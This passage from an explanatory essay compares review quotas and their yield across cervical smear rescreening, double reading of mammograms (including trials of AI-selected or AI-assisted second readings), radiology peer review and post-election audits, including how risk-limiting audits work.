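The low-prevalence effect may partly explain the low detection rate, since fewer than 1% of rescreened slides contain a lesion. But the abnormal slides are also unusually hard to catch. A trained person has already missed each one, often because it has only a few abnormal cells or because blood or inflammation hides them. A second reader as good as the first can therefore catch a much smaller share of abnormal slides than the first did.

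### Why laboratories underestimate their own errors

Laboratories also use rescreening to estimate how many abnormal slides they miss. The standard formula is

false negative rate = FN ÷ (FN + TP)

where TP is the number of abnormal slides that the first reader caught and FN the number that the first reader missed. In the CDC's example, a laboratory finds 20 abnormal slides among 1,000. It then rescreens the other 980 and finds five more, which gives a false negative rate of 5 ÷ 25 = 20%.

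This assumes that the second reader misses nothing. If rescreeners notice only 27% of the remaining abnormal slides and find five, there were probably about 19, and the true rate is 19 ÷ 39, or nearly 50%.

The same mistake makes an ordinary laboratory look excellent. Suppose it misses 20 of every 100 abnormal slides. Rescreening all its negatives at a 27% detection rate would find about five of the 20, giving a measured false negative rate of 6% instead of the true 20%. The CDC gives 5% as the lowest rate achievable with manual screening. The gap is similar in practice. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) says that most US laboratories report catching well over 95% of abnormal slides, but large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%.

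The 10% sample is also a weak basis for judging individuals. A cytotechnologist who reads 70 slides a day for 220 days reads about 15,000 a year, and a second reader checks about 1,500 of them. At the upgrade rates above, the supervisor would see only two to five upgrades at each six-monthly assessment. One more or fewer could easily be due to chance or to who did the rescreening.

### A minute on every slide

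British laboratories gave every negative slide a second look of about a minute, instead of rereading a tenth of them in full. By 1999, every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England used this "rapid review", according to *Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020).

Arbyn and Schenck pooled 14 studies of rapid review, which found additional abnormalities in 0.18% of slides and definite lesions in 0.07%. They estimated that it finds 4.7 times as many abnormal slides and 5.6 times as many lesions as fully rescreening a random 10%. Rapid review is therefore about half as likely as a full reading to catch a given abnormal slide, but it covers ten times as many slides. If a full second reading catches 27% of the misses among the slides it covers, rapid review catches about 13% of all the first readers' misses, compared with 2.7% for fully rescreening a tenth of the slides.

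The table shows the estimated time and yield of each method per 10,000 slides. The estimates assume one minute for a quick look and 4.8 minutes for a full reading, which is the fastest average pace the US cap allows. The last row uses results from one laboratory in Seattle.

| Method | Slides read again | Reading time | Abnormal slides found | Of which definite lesions | Hours per lesion found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
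| Full rescreening of a random 10% | 1,000 | 80 hours | 4 | 1.3 | 64 |
| Quick look at every negative | 10,000 | 167 hours | 18 | 7 | 24 |
| Full rescreening of every negative | 10,000 | 800 hours | 38 | 13 | 64 |
| Full rescreening of negatives from women with HPV | 414 | 33 hours | 57 | 12 | 3 |

Fully rescreening every slide finds about twice as many abnormal slides as the quick look but takes nearly five times as long. The quick look creates more work than the table includes, because it wrongly flags almost 3% of normal slides. Reading those 280 or so slides in full would add about 22 hours, which would not change the ranking. Pantanowitz and colleagues point out that in a large US laboratory, even a minute per slide may be more than the staff can manage.

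### Looking quickly before the full reading

Some laboratories move the quick look to the start, a method known as rapid prescreening. One person spends about a minute on each new slide and records a verdict without marking the slide. Someone else then reads it in full without knowing that verdict. *Metaanalysis of the accuracy of rapid prescreening relative to full screening*, by Schenck, Ellison and Hanselaar, pooled six studies of the method. On average, the quick look caught 65% of all abnormal slides and 86% of those with high-grade lesions, the most serious kind short of cancer. About 3% of abnormal slides were found only because of it. Prescreening therefore catches about as many extra errors as a quick look afterwards, for roughly the same reading time.

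Its main advantage is that the pile still contains all the abnormal slides, including the easy ones, so the laboratory can measure how many the quick look misses and correct for it. Suppose the full reading finds 90 abnormal slides and the quick look finds 70, with 60 found by both. The laboratory then knows of 100 abnormal slides, and the full reading seems to have missed 10% of them. But the quick look caught only 70% of the known cases, so both readers probably missed some others. Dividing the 10% by 0.7 gives a corrected miss rate of about 14%, which is the same as saying that the full reading missed 10 of the 70 abnormal slides found by the quick look.

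Renshaw and colleagues applied this correction to 51,792 smears at McGill University's hospital laboratory in Montreal. The laboratory's readers caught 85% of abnormal slides in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight. Individual cytotechnologists caught between 64% and 100%. A laboratory relying on routine rescreening would have had trouble seeing this spread. Even the corrected figures are probably somewhat too high, because they assume that the abnormal slides one reader misses are no harder for the other to catch.

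A laboratory can also put slides it knows are abnormal into the pile. At least two Welsh laboratories did this around 1999 to test their rapid review, according to Castanon, who does not report how many the reviewers caught. Such controls have remained uncommon. CAP Today's *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* reports that in 2010 Renshaw and Tarik Elsheikh, another pathologist, proposed using them to measure screening sensitivity because they considered the CLIA checks insufficient.

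### Choosing slides by risk

Another way to catch more errors is to reread the slides most likely to contain them. Choosing slides by simple risk groups helps somewhat. In one state laboratory listed by the CDC, rescreeners upgraded 0.7% of a random sample and 1.5% of slides from high-risk patients. *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998) reports a similar gain from targeting clinics that sent in many abnormal smears. The false negative fraction was 5.9% in the targeted groups and 3% in a random 10% sample.

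A test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the underlying cause of cervical cancer, identifies risk much better. The Seattle laboratory reread 1,096 negative slides from women aged 30 or over who had tested positive for high-risk types of the virus. It upgraded 13.9% of them and found definite lesions in 2.8%, compared with 0.3% in its routine rescreening. At these rates, the laboratory would find nearly as many lesions in 33 hours of rereading such slides as in 800 hours of rereading every negative slide. The comparison is rough because the rescreeners knew that the women had HPV, which may have made them readier to call a slide abnormal.

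Later evidence is less encouraging, because correcting the many "errors" that rescreening found made little difference to what happened next. *Rescreening of high-risk HPV positive Papanicolaou tests initially screened as negative* (Narkcham, Mody and colleagues, 2021) compared rescreening results with later biopsies. Among women with HPV types 16 or 18, which cause most cervical cancers, 29% of those whose slides were upgraded from negative had a high-grade lesion or cancer, against 11% of those whose slides stayed negative. But guidelines already recommend a close examination of the cervix for all these women, so the upgrade seldom changes their care. Among women with other high-risk types, the figures were 9.3% and 6.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

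The CLIA quota awkwardly combines random and high-risk slides. The CDC notes that a laboratory has to leave out the high-risk slides when it calculates its false negative rate. A mostly random sample, however, catches few errors. In a survey of 541 laboratories by Neal, Brainard and colleagues (2013), *Prospective and Retrospective Review of Gynecologic Cytopathology*, 85% rescreened more than the required 10%, but 72% said that high-risk cases made up less than a fifth of what they rescreened. A consensus conference recommended rescreening every readily identifiable negative smear with a positive HPV test. In a separate survey, *Rescreening Practices of Negative Papanicolaou Tests With Positive Human Papillomavirus Test Result*, 59% of laboratories did not use HPV results to choose slides.

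Since September 2018, laboratories in Wales have tested samples for HPV first and used the result to decide which slides to read. Most of the slides that cytotechnologists now see come from women who tested positive. The share they reported as high-grade rose to 2.6% in 2018/19, from no more than 1.5% in earlier years. Castanon expects that rapid review may become obsolete as a result.

### Is 100 slides a day too many?

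Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists (CAP), told Paxton that the cap's original numbers "were just decided upon without any scientific backing". She still considered workload limits one of the main reasons quality had risen since 1988, and much more effective than the competence tests readers have to take. This is plausible, since a reader with a quota of 200 slides in eight hours had only 2.4 minutes for each. But it is an expert's judgement, and several other rules changed at the same time.

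Most of the evidence on speed comes from machine-assisted reading, in which an imaging system scans the slide and picks out the fields most likely to contain abnormal cells. The ThinPrep system picks 22 fields and FocalPoint picks ten. If the cytotechnologist sees nothing abnormal in those fields, she classifies the slide as negative; otherwise she must search the whole slide.

Elsheikh (2015) describes two studies, one of them his own, in which three cytotechnologists gradually increased their pace over several weeks. In his study, when they read more than 100 slides a day, the share of slides they called abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. The false negative fraction rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, though with so few readers the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.08). They sped up mostly by spending less time on the fields the imaging system selected and by searching fewer whole slides. The other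 study had similar results. A review by Renshaw and Elsheikh found that workload did not affect accuracy below 60 slides a day, and that above about 103 the imaging system no longer helped readers find more high-grade lesions.

This seems to conflict with the English breast-screening data, in which a faster pace did no harm, but the conditions differed. The breast-screening experts sped up of their own accord during a session, while the cytotechnologists deliberately worked faster than normal for weeks. Three readers per study is weak evidence for any exact limit, but the results suggest that detection gets worse somewhere around 100 slides a day.

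Under US rules, a machine-assisted slide counts as half a slide if the reader checks only the selected fields, so someone can read up to 200 a day rather than 100. A full search without the machine counts as one slide, and a full search after checking the fields counts as one and a half. A reader who goes on to search the whole slide therefore uses three times as much of the daily limit as one who passes it as negative after checking the fields. When readers are under pressure to get through many slides, this rewards them for not looking further.

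In 2011, the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories using these systems average no more than 70 slides a day on this count. If readers search a fifth of slides in full, that allows 100 actual slides, because 80 count as a half each and 20 as one and a half. The society also proposed that readers search at least 15% of slides in full, so that they couldn't gain speed by skipping those searches. It advised no more than seven hours of screening a day, because fatigue and discomfort increase over time. In *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012), ASCT, a society of cytotechnologists, agreed that a limit of 100 was too high. The consultant Gill, in *Automated Cytology Workload* (2012), thought almost any lower limit would help but called adjusting the numbers alone "insufficient".

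Under the rules, 100 slides is an absolute maximum and must not serve as a performance target. Each cytotechnologist's limit must also be based on individual ability, but Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, estimated that 95% to 99% had the maximum as their personal limit. He told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch someone reading too many slides. Laboratories checked the daily total but not the hours worked, so a person who read 60 slides in four hours seemed to be within the limit, even though the maximum for four hours was 50.

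### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent federal changes have mostly concerned where people read slides. In September 2025, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which enforces CLIA, stopped allowing people to review digital cytology images remotely from places without their own CLIA certificate, according to *CMS Memo Revokes Remote Review of Cytology Digital Images* (2025) from the American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP). ASCP asked CMS to reconsider in February 2026. CMS also invited comments on a wider update of the CLIA regulations until 14 September 2026, according to MLO's *CMS seeks public input for updating CLIA regulations*.

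New York has long had a stricter limit than the federal government. Its standard limit is 80 Pap slides a day, which a laboratory director can raise to 96 for an accurate and experienced reader. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the limit to 100 for everyone and deleting the procedure for individual increases. Laboratories would still have to set personal limits based on performance. The change may affect few laboratories. In a survey cited by ASCP (2012), 59 of 67 New York laboratories reported rates below about 70 slides a day, and only three reported more than 90. But the change would remove the requirement that readers show good results before going above 80, and accuracy is most in doubt among the fastest readers.

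## Two readers for every mammogram, and spot checks of other scans

US laboratories reread a tenth of their negative Pap smears, but most European breast-screening programmes have two people read every mammogram. The AI Act sets a similar two-person rule for face recognition matches. In the United States, one reader per mammogram is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. European programmes record each reader's decision and later learn which women had cancer, so researchers can work out what the second reader adds.

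### How the two readers work

England invites women aged 50 to 70 for screening every three years. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) describes the practice at 46 English centres. About half of the 360 readers were radiologists, and most of the others were radiographers with advanced training. Each had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. They read them in batches of about 35 women.

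The centres told readers to judge independently, but only 16 of the 46 had software that hid the first reader's decision from the second. The two readers disagreed about roughly 3.5% of women, and these cases went to arbitration. At 13 centres a third reader made the decision, and at the other 33 a group of two or more readers did. Some centres also sent cases to arbitration when both readers wanted a recall, to limit the number of recalls.

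### What the second reader adds

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) gives the results for 1.1 million of these women. The first readers wanted to recall 58,863 women, of whom 8,783 turned out to have cancer. After the second reading and arbitration, the centres recalled 45,768 women and found 9,656 cancers. Double reading found 873 more cancers (10%) with 13,095 fewer recalls (22%). The true gain in cancers is probably slightly smaller, because the first readers' count excludes any cancer they spotted if arbitration overruled the recall.

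Without arbitration, a second reader tends to increase both cancer detection and recalls. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in a Dutch region that did not use arbitration, a second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls from 3.0% to 3.6%. Arbitrating disagreements between readers can remove unnecessary recalls, but it doesn't always reduce the total. In a Spanish programme that used consensus or arbitration, double reading recalled 1,366 of 28,636 women, against 1,322 for single reading, and found 148 cancers instead of 137, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*. The difference in detection could easily be due to chance.

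In the English data, finding one extra cancer took about 1,280 second readings, or 21 hours of an expert's time at about a minute each. Those readings also spared 15 women a recall. The extra cancers may matter less than the average one. Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier English analysis in which the cancers that only the second reader found were smaller and of lower grade. Finding these early may save lives, or it may be overdiagnosis, leading to the treatment of tumours that would never have caused harm.

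### Why two readers don't find 94% of cancers

Suppose two readers each find 75% of cancers and their misses are independent. Both then miss the same cancer 25% × 25% = 6.25% of the time, so together they find about 94%. Real programmes find fewer. Germany's programme found about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016 despite double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

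*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers 2,041 cancers, including 562 interval cancers, which were diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. The first readers flagged 63.7% of all the cancers. An equally good and independent second reader would have raised this to 87%, but the figure after both readings was 73.9%. The first readers had missed 740 cancers, and the rest of the process recovered a net 208 of them, or 28%. This is close to the 27% of missed abnormal slides that Pap smear rescreeners caught.

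Many of the missed cancers were probably impossible to see. Experts who look back at earlier mammograms, knowing that the woman later had cancer, find visible signs in 20% to 25% of interval cancers, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. If the same share applied here and we exclude the other interval cancers, the first readers found nearly 80% of the visible cancers and the full process found about 92%. Two independent readers would have found about 95%. So most of the gap comes from tumours that no reader could have seen, and a smaller part from visible but difficult ones that both readers missed.

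Arbitration also dismisses some correct findings. The first readers had flagged 39 of the 562 interval cancers, but only 30 were still flagged after the full process, so the process dropped at least nine. Two other studies found that women whose scans were discussed and dismissed had more interval cancers than women whom both readers had cleared. The programme gives both groups the same all-clear.

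### Whether the second reader should see the first opinion

Cooper and colleagues compared women whose second reader could see the first reader's decision with women whose second reader could not. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, the second wanted a recall in 2.3% of cases either way. Second readers apparently copied some of their colleagues' recall decisions, but seeing that a colleague had found nothing suspicious did not seem to influence them.

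This matters because most centres sent only disagreements to arbitration, so if the second reader copied the first reader's false alarm, the woman could be recalled without further review. Where the software hid the first decision, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% where it did not. There was no clear difference in the number of cancers found. The comparison wasn't randomised, and part of the difference must have other causes, because first readers, who had nobody to copy, also recalled fewer women when the second reader could not see their decisions. Hiding the first decision may matter more where there is no arbitration. In a Dutch study without arbitration, pairs of readers found 83% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first decision and 76% when they could.

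A second reader with the final say can also dismiss cancers that the first reader found. In a small experiment in Strasbourg, reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had radiologists review marks that another radiologist or an AI had made on the scans of 220 women. Across all the readings, the second readers found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first had missed but dropped 13 of the 316 that the first had found, a net gain of seven. A rule that requires a second person to approve each decision, but doesn't require an independent judgement or a way to settle disagreements, could easily produce a gain this small.

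### Reading in opposite orders

The English centres were taking part in a trial of an inexpensive change to double reading, in which one of the two readers starts from the end of the batch. If attention fades over a batch, two people who read it in the same order will both be least alert for the same women. When they read in opposite orders, at least one of them should be fresh for each woman. Earlier records suggested that this might find one extra cancer per 2,000 women.

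The trial randomly assigned 37,688 batches of mammograms, covering 1,194,147 women, to the same order or opposite orders for the two readers. Readers using opposite orders found cancer in 0.88% of women, compared with 0.87% for those using the same order. They recalled 4.14% of women, compared with 4.17%, and disagreed about 3.43%, compared with 3.48%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The confidence interval for detection ruled out a gain of more than one cancer per 2,500 women, a smaller gain than the researchers had hoped for.

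The reason seems to be that there was no decline in detection to correct. It held steady over a batch of 40, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, as it did in the longer sessions described above. The trial's result was also the same at the centres that hid the first reader's decision, so it can't be explained by second readers copying the first.

### Letting an AI decide who gets a second reader

A flat rule requires a second reading of every mammogram, whether it is obviously normal or shows a doubtful shadow. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested an alternative in which an AI system selected the scans that two people would read. The trial recruited about 106,000 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned half to ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography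 Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the alternative worked.

The system, Transpara, gave each scan in the other half a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Each score was meant to cover about a tenth of scans, but only 7.2% scored 10, so the quota for second readings fell from 100% to about 7%. Radiologists could see the risk score while they read. If a scan scored 8 or more, they first read it without the AI's marks and could then switch on marks showing where the AI had found something suspicious.

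Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with the earlier results.

| Outcome | With AI (53,043 women) | Double reading without AI (52,872 women) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44% fewer |
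| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 29% more |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) | 8% more, not statistically significant |
| False alarms | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) | 1% more, not statistically significant |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | 12% fewer, not statistically significant |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% | 6.7 percentage points more |
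| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% | none |

Interval cancers were the main outcome, because they include the cancers that screening missed. The trial tested whether the AI procedure led to at most 20% more of them than double reading. It led to 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The procedure therefore met the limit, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

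Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers in the following two years (82 in the AI group and 93 in the other). Some of the remaining 65 were probably cancers that ordinary screening would have caught in a later round. Others may be overdiagnosis or chance. Most of the 76 were small invasive cancers, and the least aggressive kind of early, non-invasive cancer did not increase, so overdiagnosis is less likely to explain most of them.

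The important result for review quotas is that the AI group did at least as well with 93% fewer second readings. On the English figures, dropping the second reader altogether would lose about 9% of cancers. But the AI both chose the scans for double reading and helped the radiologists read them, so the trial can't show how well the risk-based quota would have done without the AI's marks and scores.

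The scores may have helped by changing what radiologists expected. The researchers wanted them to know when cancer was likely, so that they would miss fewer cancers among high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms among low-risk ones. This deliberately uses the mechanism behind the low-prevalence effect. Cancer is more common among the scans sorted as high-risk, so radiologists who know a scan is in that group have reason to flag it on weaker evidence. But a radiologist who trusts a low score may overlook a cancer that the AI missed.

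The trial used one AI system and one type of X-ray machine, and only 16 radiologists read the mammograms. Sweden also recalls unusually few women. The results may not carry over to a programme with less experienced readers or a different system.

### When the AI and the readers disagree

An AI could be a more independent second reader than a colleague, because it makes different mistakes. In the comparison of 2,041 cancers, an AI was set to find exactly as many cancers as the first readers did. It flagged 139 of the interval cancers, while the first readers flagged 39. Whether this helps patients depends on what people do with the AI's warnings.

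In Germany, 119 radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use an AI viewer. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues' *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covered 461,818 women, all of whom still had two human readers. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled women at about the same rate. The unadjusted detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. More than half of the adjusted gain came from non-invasive cancers, so overdiagnosis is more of a concern here than in MASAI.

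The German software alerted radiologists when they cleared a scan it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They also sent 8,032 scans that the AI had labelled normal to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls but only 20 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with 1% of those recalled despite a "normal" label. The published results do not include how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts radiologists rejected later developed cancer.

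Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled normal and 30 seconds on those without a label. The faster reading could be sensible, since most scans labelled normal are easy, or it could be the beginning of automation bias, and we can't tell which from reading times alone.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, went further and replaced the second reader with Google's AI, using old scans from 50,000 women at two London centres. 22 readers arbitrated the disagreements as they would in practice. The AI could not handle 8.7% of the scans. Counting those, human readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the total time saved is about 40%. The final results with AI were about as good as with two human readers.

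The results could have been better, because the arbiters overruled 93 correct warnings from the AI. The data included cancers that doctors found only between screenings or at the next round three years later. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI between them flagged about a third of these cancers, more than twice as many as two human readers did. After arbitration, the share fell to between 8% and 9%, not much more than the two human readers' share.

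The arbiters' mistakes are understandable, because 93% of the cases they had to settle involved no cancer. They rightly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. In nearly half of the 84 overruled cases that the researchers could check, the AI had marked the wrong place or only one of several cancers. The arbiters also often had earlier mammograms that showed no change, which the AI did not use. In the formula for errors corrected, the AI raised the detection rate, but arbitration lowered the chance that a detection would change the outcome, because the arbiters couldn't always recognise when the AI was right.

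A Scottish study kept both human readers and used AI to choose cases for a third look. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, followed 10,889 women in Grampian. The AI flagged 1,345 scans that double reading had cleared. Human reviewers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. Four of the 11 had previously been dismissed at arbitration.

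That is 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans reviewed, almost as many as the 9.7 per 1,000 that double reading found among all the women. Two or three people took part in each review, and most reviews took less than half a minute, so finding each extra cancer took roughly two or three hours of expert time. The English second readers needed about 21 hours for each extra cancer. The comparison is rough, and Grampian's extra review increased recalls by 11% while the English process reduced them. Even so, the comparison shows how much more a reviewer can find when something other than chance or a flat rule selects the cases.

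These results fit poorly with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that radiologists often followed an AI's wrong suggestions. MASAI's radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the AI's finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. In Strasbourg, second readers were about twice as likely to correct a wrong opinion from the AI as an equally wrong one from a human, mostly by removing false alarms. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI (19% against 14%). One likely explanation is that screening radiologists have learned to dismiss most suspicious marks because few are cancer, which protects them from an AI's false alarms but not from its misses.

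### Spot checks in American radiology

Radiologists also read CT scans, MRI scans and ordinary X-rays, and usually only one radiologist signs each report. US practices have long checked this work through RADPEER, a scheme run by the American College of Radiology. When radiologists compare a patient's new scan with an older one, they also score the colleague's report on the older scan, and practices do this for a small fixed share of past scans. The scores range from agreement to a serious miss and record whether a discrepancy was likely to matter for the patient's care.

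Unlike double reading, this review quota checks the original report after doctors have acted on it, so it can rarely prevent harm. It also covers only patients who come back for another scan, so the reviewed cases are not a random sample of all reports. Its main use is to measure how often radiologists make mistakes and to identify those who make too many.

Spot checks depend on reviewers reporting what they notice. RADPEER and similar schemes record fewer errors than expected, especially serious ones, according to *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*. Some critics attribute this to radiologists' reluctance to criticise colleagues. In some studies where radiologists read the same scans without knowing each other's opinions, they disagreed in 30% of cases or more.

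Part of the gap has causes other than politeness. Most disagreements concern something the first radiologist missed, and research studies include more abnormal scans, so there is more to miss. Researchers also record small findings that an ordinary report would leave out. A fairer comparison may be with consultants who check trainees' reports before they become final, since correcting those reports is part of their job. In *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, consultants disagreed with 14% of trainees' provisional reports on 1,250 CT scans. Using RADPEER's scale, they rated 3% of the cases as clinically significant misses that the trainee should have caught. Trainees make more mistakes than qualified radiologists, so these figures don't give the true rate for RADPEER either.

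Reviewers' reluctance to report errors lowers the recorded error rate further, from p × d (the true rate times the detection rate) to p × d × w, where w is the share of noticed errors that they report. If 5% of reports are wrong, and reviewers notice 60% of the errors and report a fifth of those, the practice would record an error rate of 0.6%. A larger quota would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true rate of 5%.

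This is one reason why many radiologists now prefer peer learning, in which a department collects and discusses instructive mistakes instead of scoring a fixed share of reports. Nobody is graded for a mistake, so colleagues have less reason to hide one. *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology*, which describes a network of municipal outpatient hospitals, likewise argues that errors found in review should be used to educate radiologists rather than punish them, for example through conferences on missed cases.

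But a department can no longer use these cases to estimate its error rate, because people choose them for being instructive. A radiologist who makes many mistakes may go unnoticed. English breast screening can both learn from misses and measure them, because it has evidence that doesn't depend on colleagues' willingness to report them. Centres review interval cancers every month, compare each reader's results with those of their peers, and have every reader take a yearly test on a set of mammograms.

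## Sampling audits of ballots and public spending

Ballots are much easier to check than scans, because two people reading the same ballot usually agree on how it was marked. Election audits therefore show what sampling can do when reviewers miss very little.

### Recounting a fixed share

In most US elections, machines count the paper ballots and officials then count some of them again by hand. California has required such checks since the 1960s, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*. As the California Secretary of State explains, the state's review quota, called the 1% manual tally, requires officials to hand-count the votes in 1% of precincts (local voting districts), or in one precinct if 1% is less than one. They draw the precincts at random after the polls close, add one for any race the draw missed, and report every discrepancy and how they resolved it. Massachusetts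 has a similar rule for presidential elections, with a 3% quota.

If machines miscount in the same share of precincts, a 1% hand-count quota is more likely to find a miscount in a large county than in a small one. Suppose that share is 5%. A county with 400 precincts counts four by hand and has about a 19% chance of finding any miscount, because the chance that all four are sound is about 0.95⁴, or 81%. A county with 4,000 precincts counts 40 and has about an 87% chance. To roughly match that chance, the smaller county would also have to count about 40 precincts, or 10% of its total.

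Finding a miscount also doesn't show whether the right candidate won. A few misread ballots could change the result of a close race but not a landslide, and the 1% rule requires the same amount of counting in both. A California working group made this point in 2007, in a passage quoted in CTVotersCount's *CA, Post-Election Audit Standards Working Group, Report*. Researchers had mostly calculated the chance that a sample would contain at least one error if the machines had named the wrong winner. The group thought they should instead calculate the chance that a wrong outcome would have produced more errors in the sample than were found.

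Maryland used to hand-count at least 2% of precincts, plus 1% of early, absentee and provisional votes. Officials had 120 days to finish, and by law the tally could not affect the certified result, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2025). Like the RADPEER checks in radiology, the tally could only help to improve later work.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

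A risk-limiting audit has no fixed quota. Officials decide how much risk of confirming a wrong winner they will accept, and the amount of counting follows from that and from the results. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe the procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*:

1. Officials set a risk limit, such as 10%. This is the largest acceptable chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count if the reported outcome is wrong.
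2. They prepare a manifest, which lists every batch of ballots and how many it contains.
3. They roll dice in public to produce a starting number, which a published formula turns into a random selection of ballots.
4. People read those ballots by hand and update a running test of the evidence.
5. If the evidence is strong enough, the audit stops. Otherwise they draw more ballots, if necessary until they have counted them all, and the full count then replaces the reported result.

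In the simplest version, called ballot polling, the auditors only need to know the reported winner and that candidate's reported share of the vote. If the share is 60%, Lindeman and Stark subtract a tolerance of one percentage point, which leaves 59%. A test figure T starts at 1. Each ballot for the winner multiplies T by 2 × 0.59 = 1.18, and each valid ballot for anyone else multiplies it by 2 × 0.41 = 0.82. The auditors confirm the result if T rises above 9.9 and count every ballot if it falls below 0.011. If the first 14 ballots are all for the winner, T reaches 10.15 and the auditors confirm the result.

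The 9.9 comes from the 10% risk limit. If the race was a tie, half the ballots multiply T by 1.18 and half by 0.82, so T stays the same on average. A figure that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average can reach 9.9 in only about one audit in ten. If the reported winner lost, T tends to shrink, and the chance of reaching 9.9 is smaller.

The risk limit is the maximum chance that an audit leaves a wrong reported outcome uncorrected, not the chance that the final result is wrong. If one reported outcome in 100 were wrong, audits with a 10% limit would leave at most one outcome in 1,000 uncorrected. Mistakes by hand counters do less harm than wrong overrides in other kinds of review, because misreading a sampled ballot usually only makes the audit longer. An audit can overturn a correct outcome only if a full hand count gets the winner wrong.

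### Closer races need larger samples

With a 10% risk limit, ballot polling examines an average of 120 ballots if the winner has 60% of the vote, 480 at 55% and 3,860 at 52%. The size of the electorate hardly matters. Barack Obama won California in 2008 with 61.1% of the vote, and Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots could have confirmed his win. A 1% sample would have been about 137,000 ballots, although the manual tally also covers every other race.

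A ballot comparison audit, which checks each sampled ballot against the machine's record of that ballot, needs far fewer ballots in a close race than a ballot-polling audit does. The table gives the initial sample size for each method at a 5% risk limit. Maryland's legislative analysts calculated the ballot-polling figures for the 2022 governor's race, which had a margin of 32 points, and for three closer hypothetical races. The comparison figures come from Lindeman and Stark's rule, adapted to the same risk limit, and assume that every sampled ballot matches the machine's record.

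| Winning margin | Ballot polling | Ballot comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 points | 58 ballots | about 20 ballots |
| 5 points | 2,307 | about 125 |
| 1 point | 57,095 | about 620 |
| 0.5 points | 229,445 | about 1,250 |

Halving a small margin quadruples the sample needed for ballot polling but only doubles it for a comparison audit. In a poll, some ballots for the loser are expected even if the count was perfect, so each ballot carries little information. In a comparison, nearly every ballot should match the machine's record. Machines would have to misread at least 0.5% of ballots to create a false one-point lead by giving the loser's votes to the winner. By the rule of three, 600 sampled ballots without a mismatch are enough to reject that error rate at 95% confidence. The table's figure of 620 includes a small safety allowance.

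The sample grows when auditors find machine errors that favoured the winner. With a 5-point margin and a 10% risk limit, they need to check 96 ballots if all of them match the machine's records. Each ballot on which the machine overstated the winner's lead by one vote adds 28 ballots to the sample, and each vote it moved from the loser to the winner adds 140.

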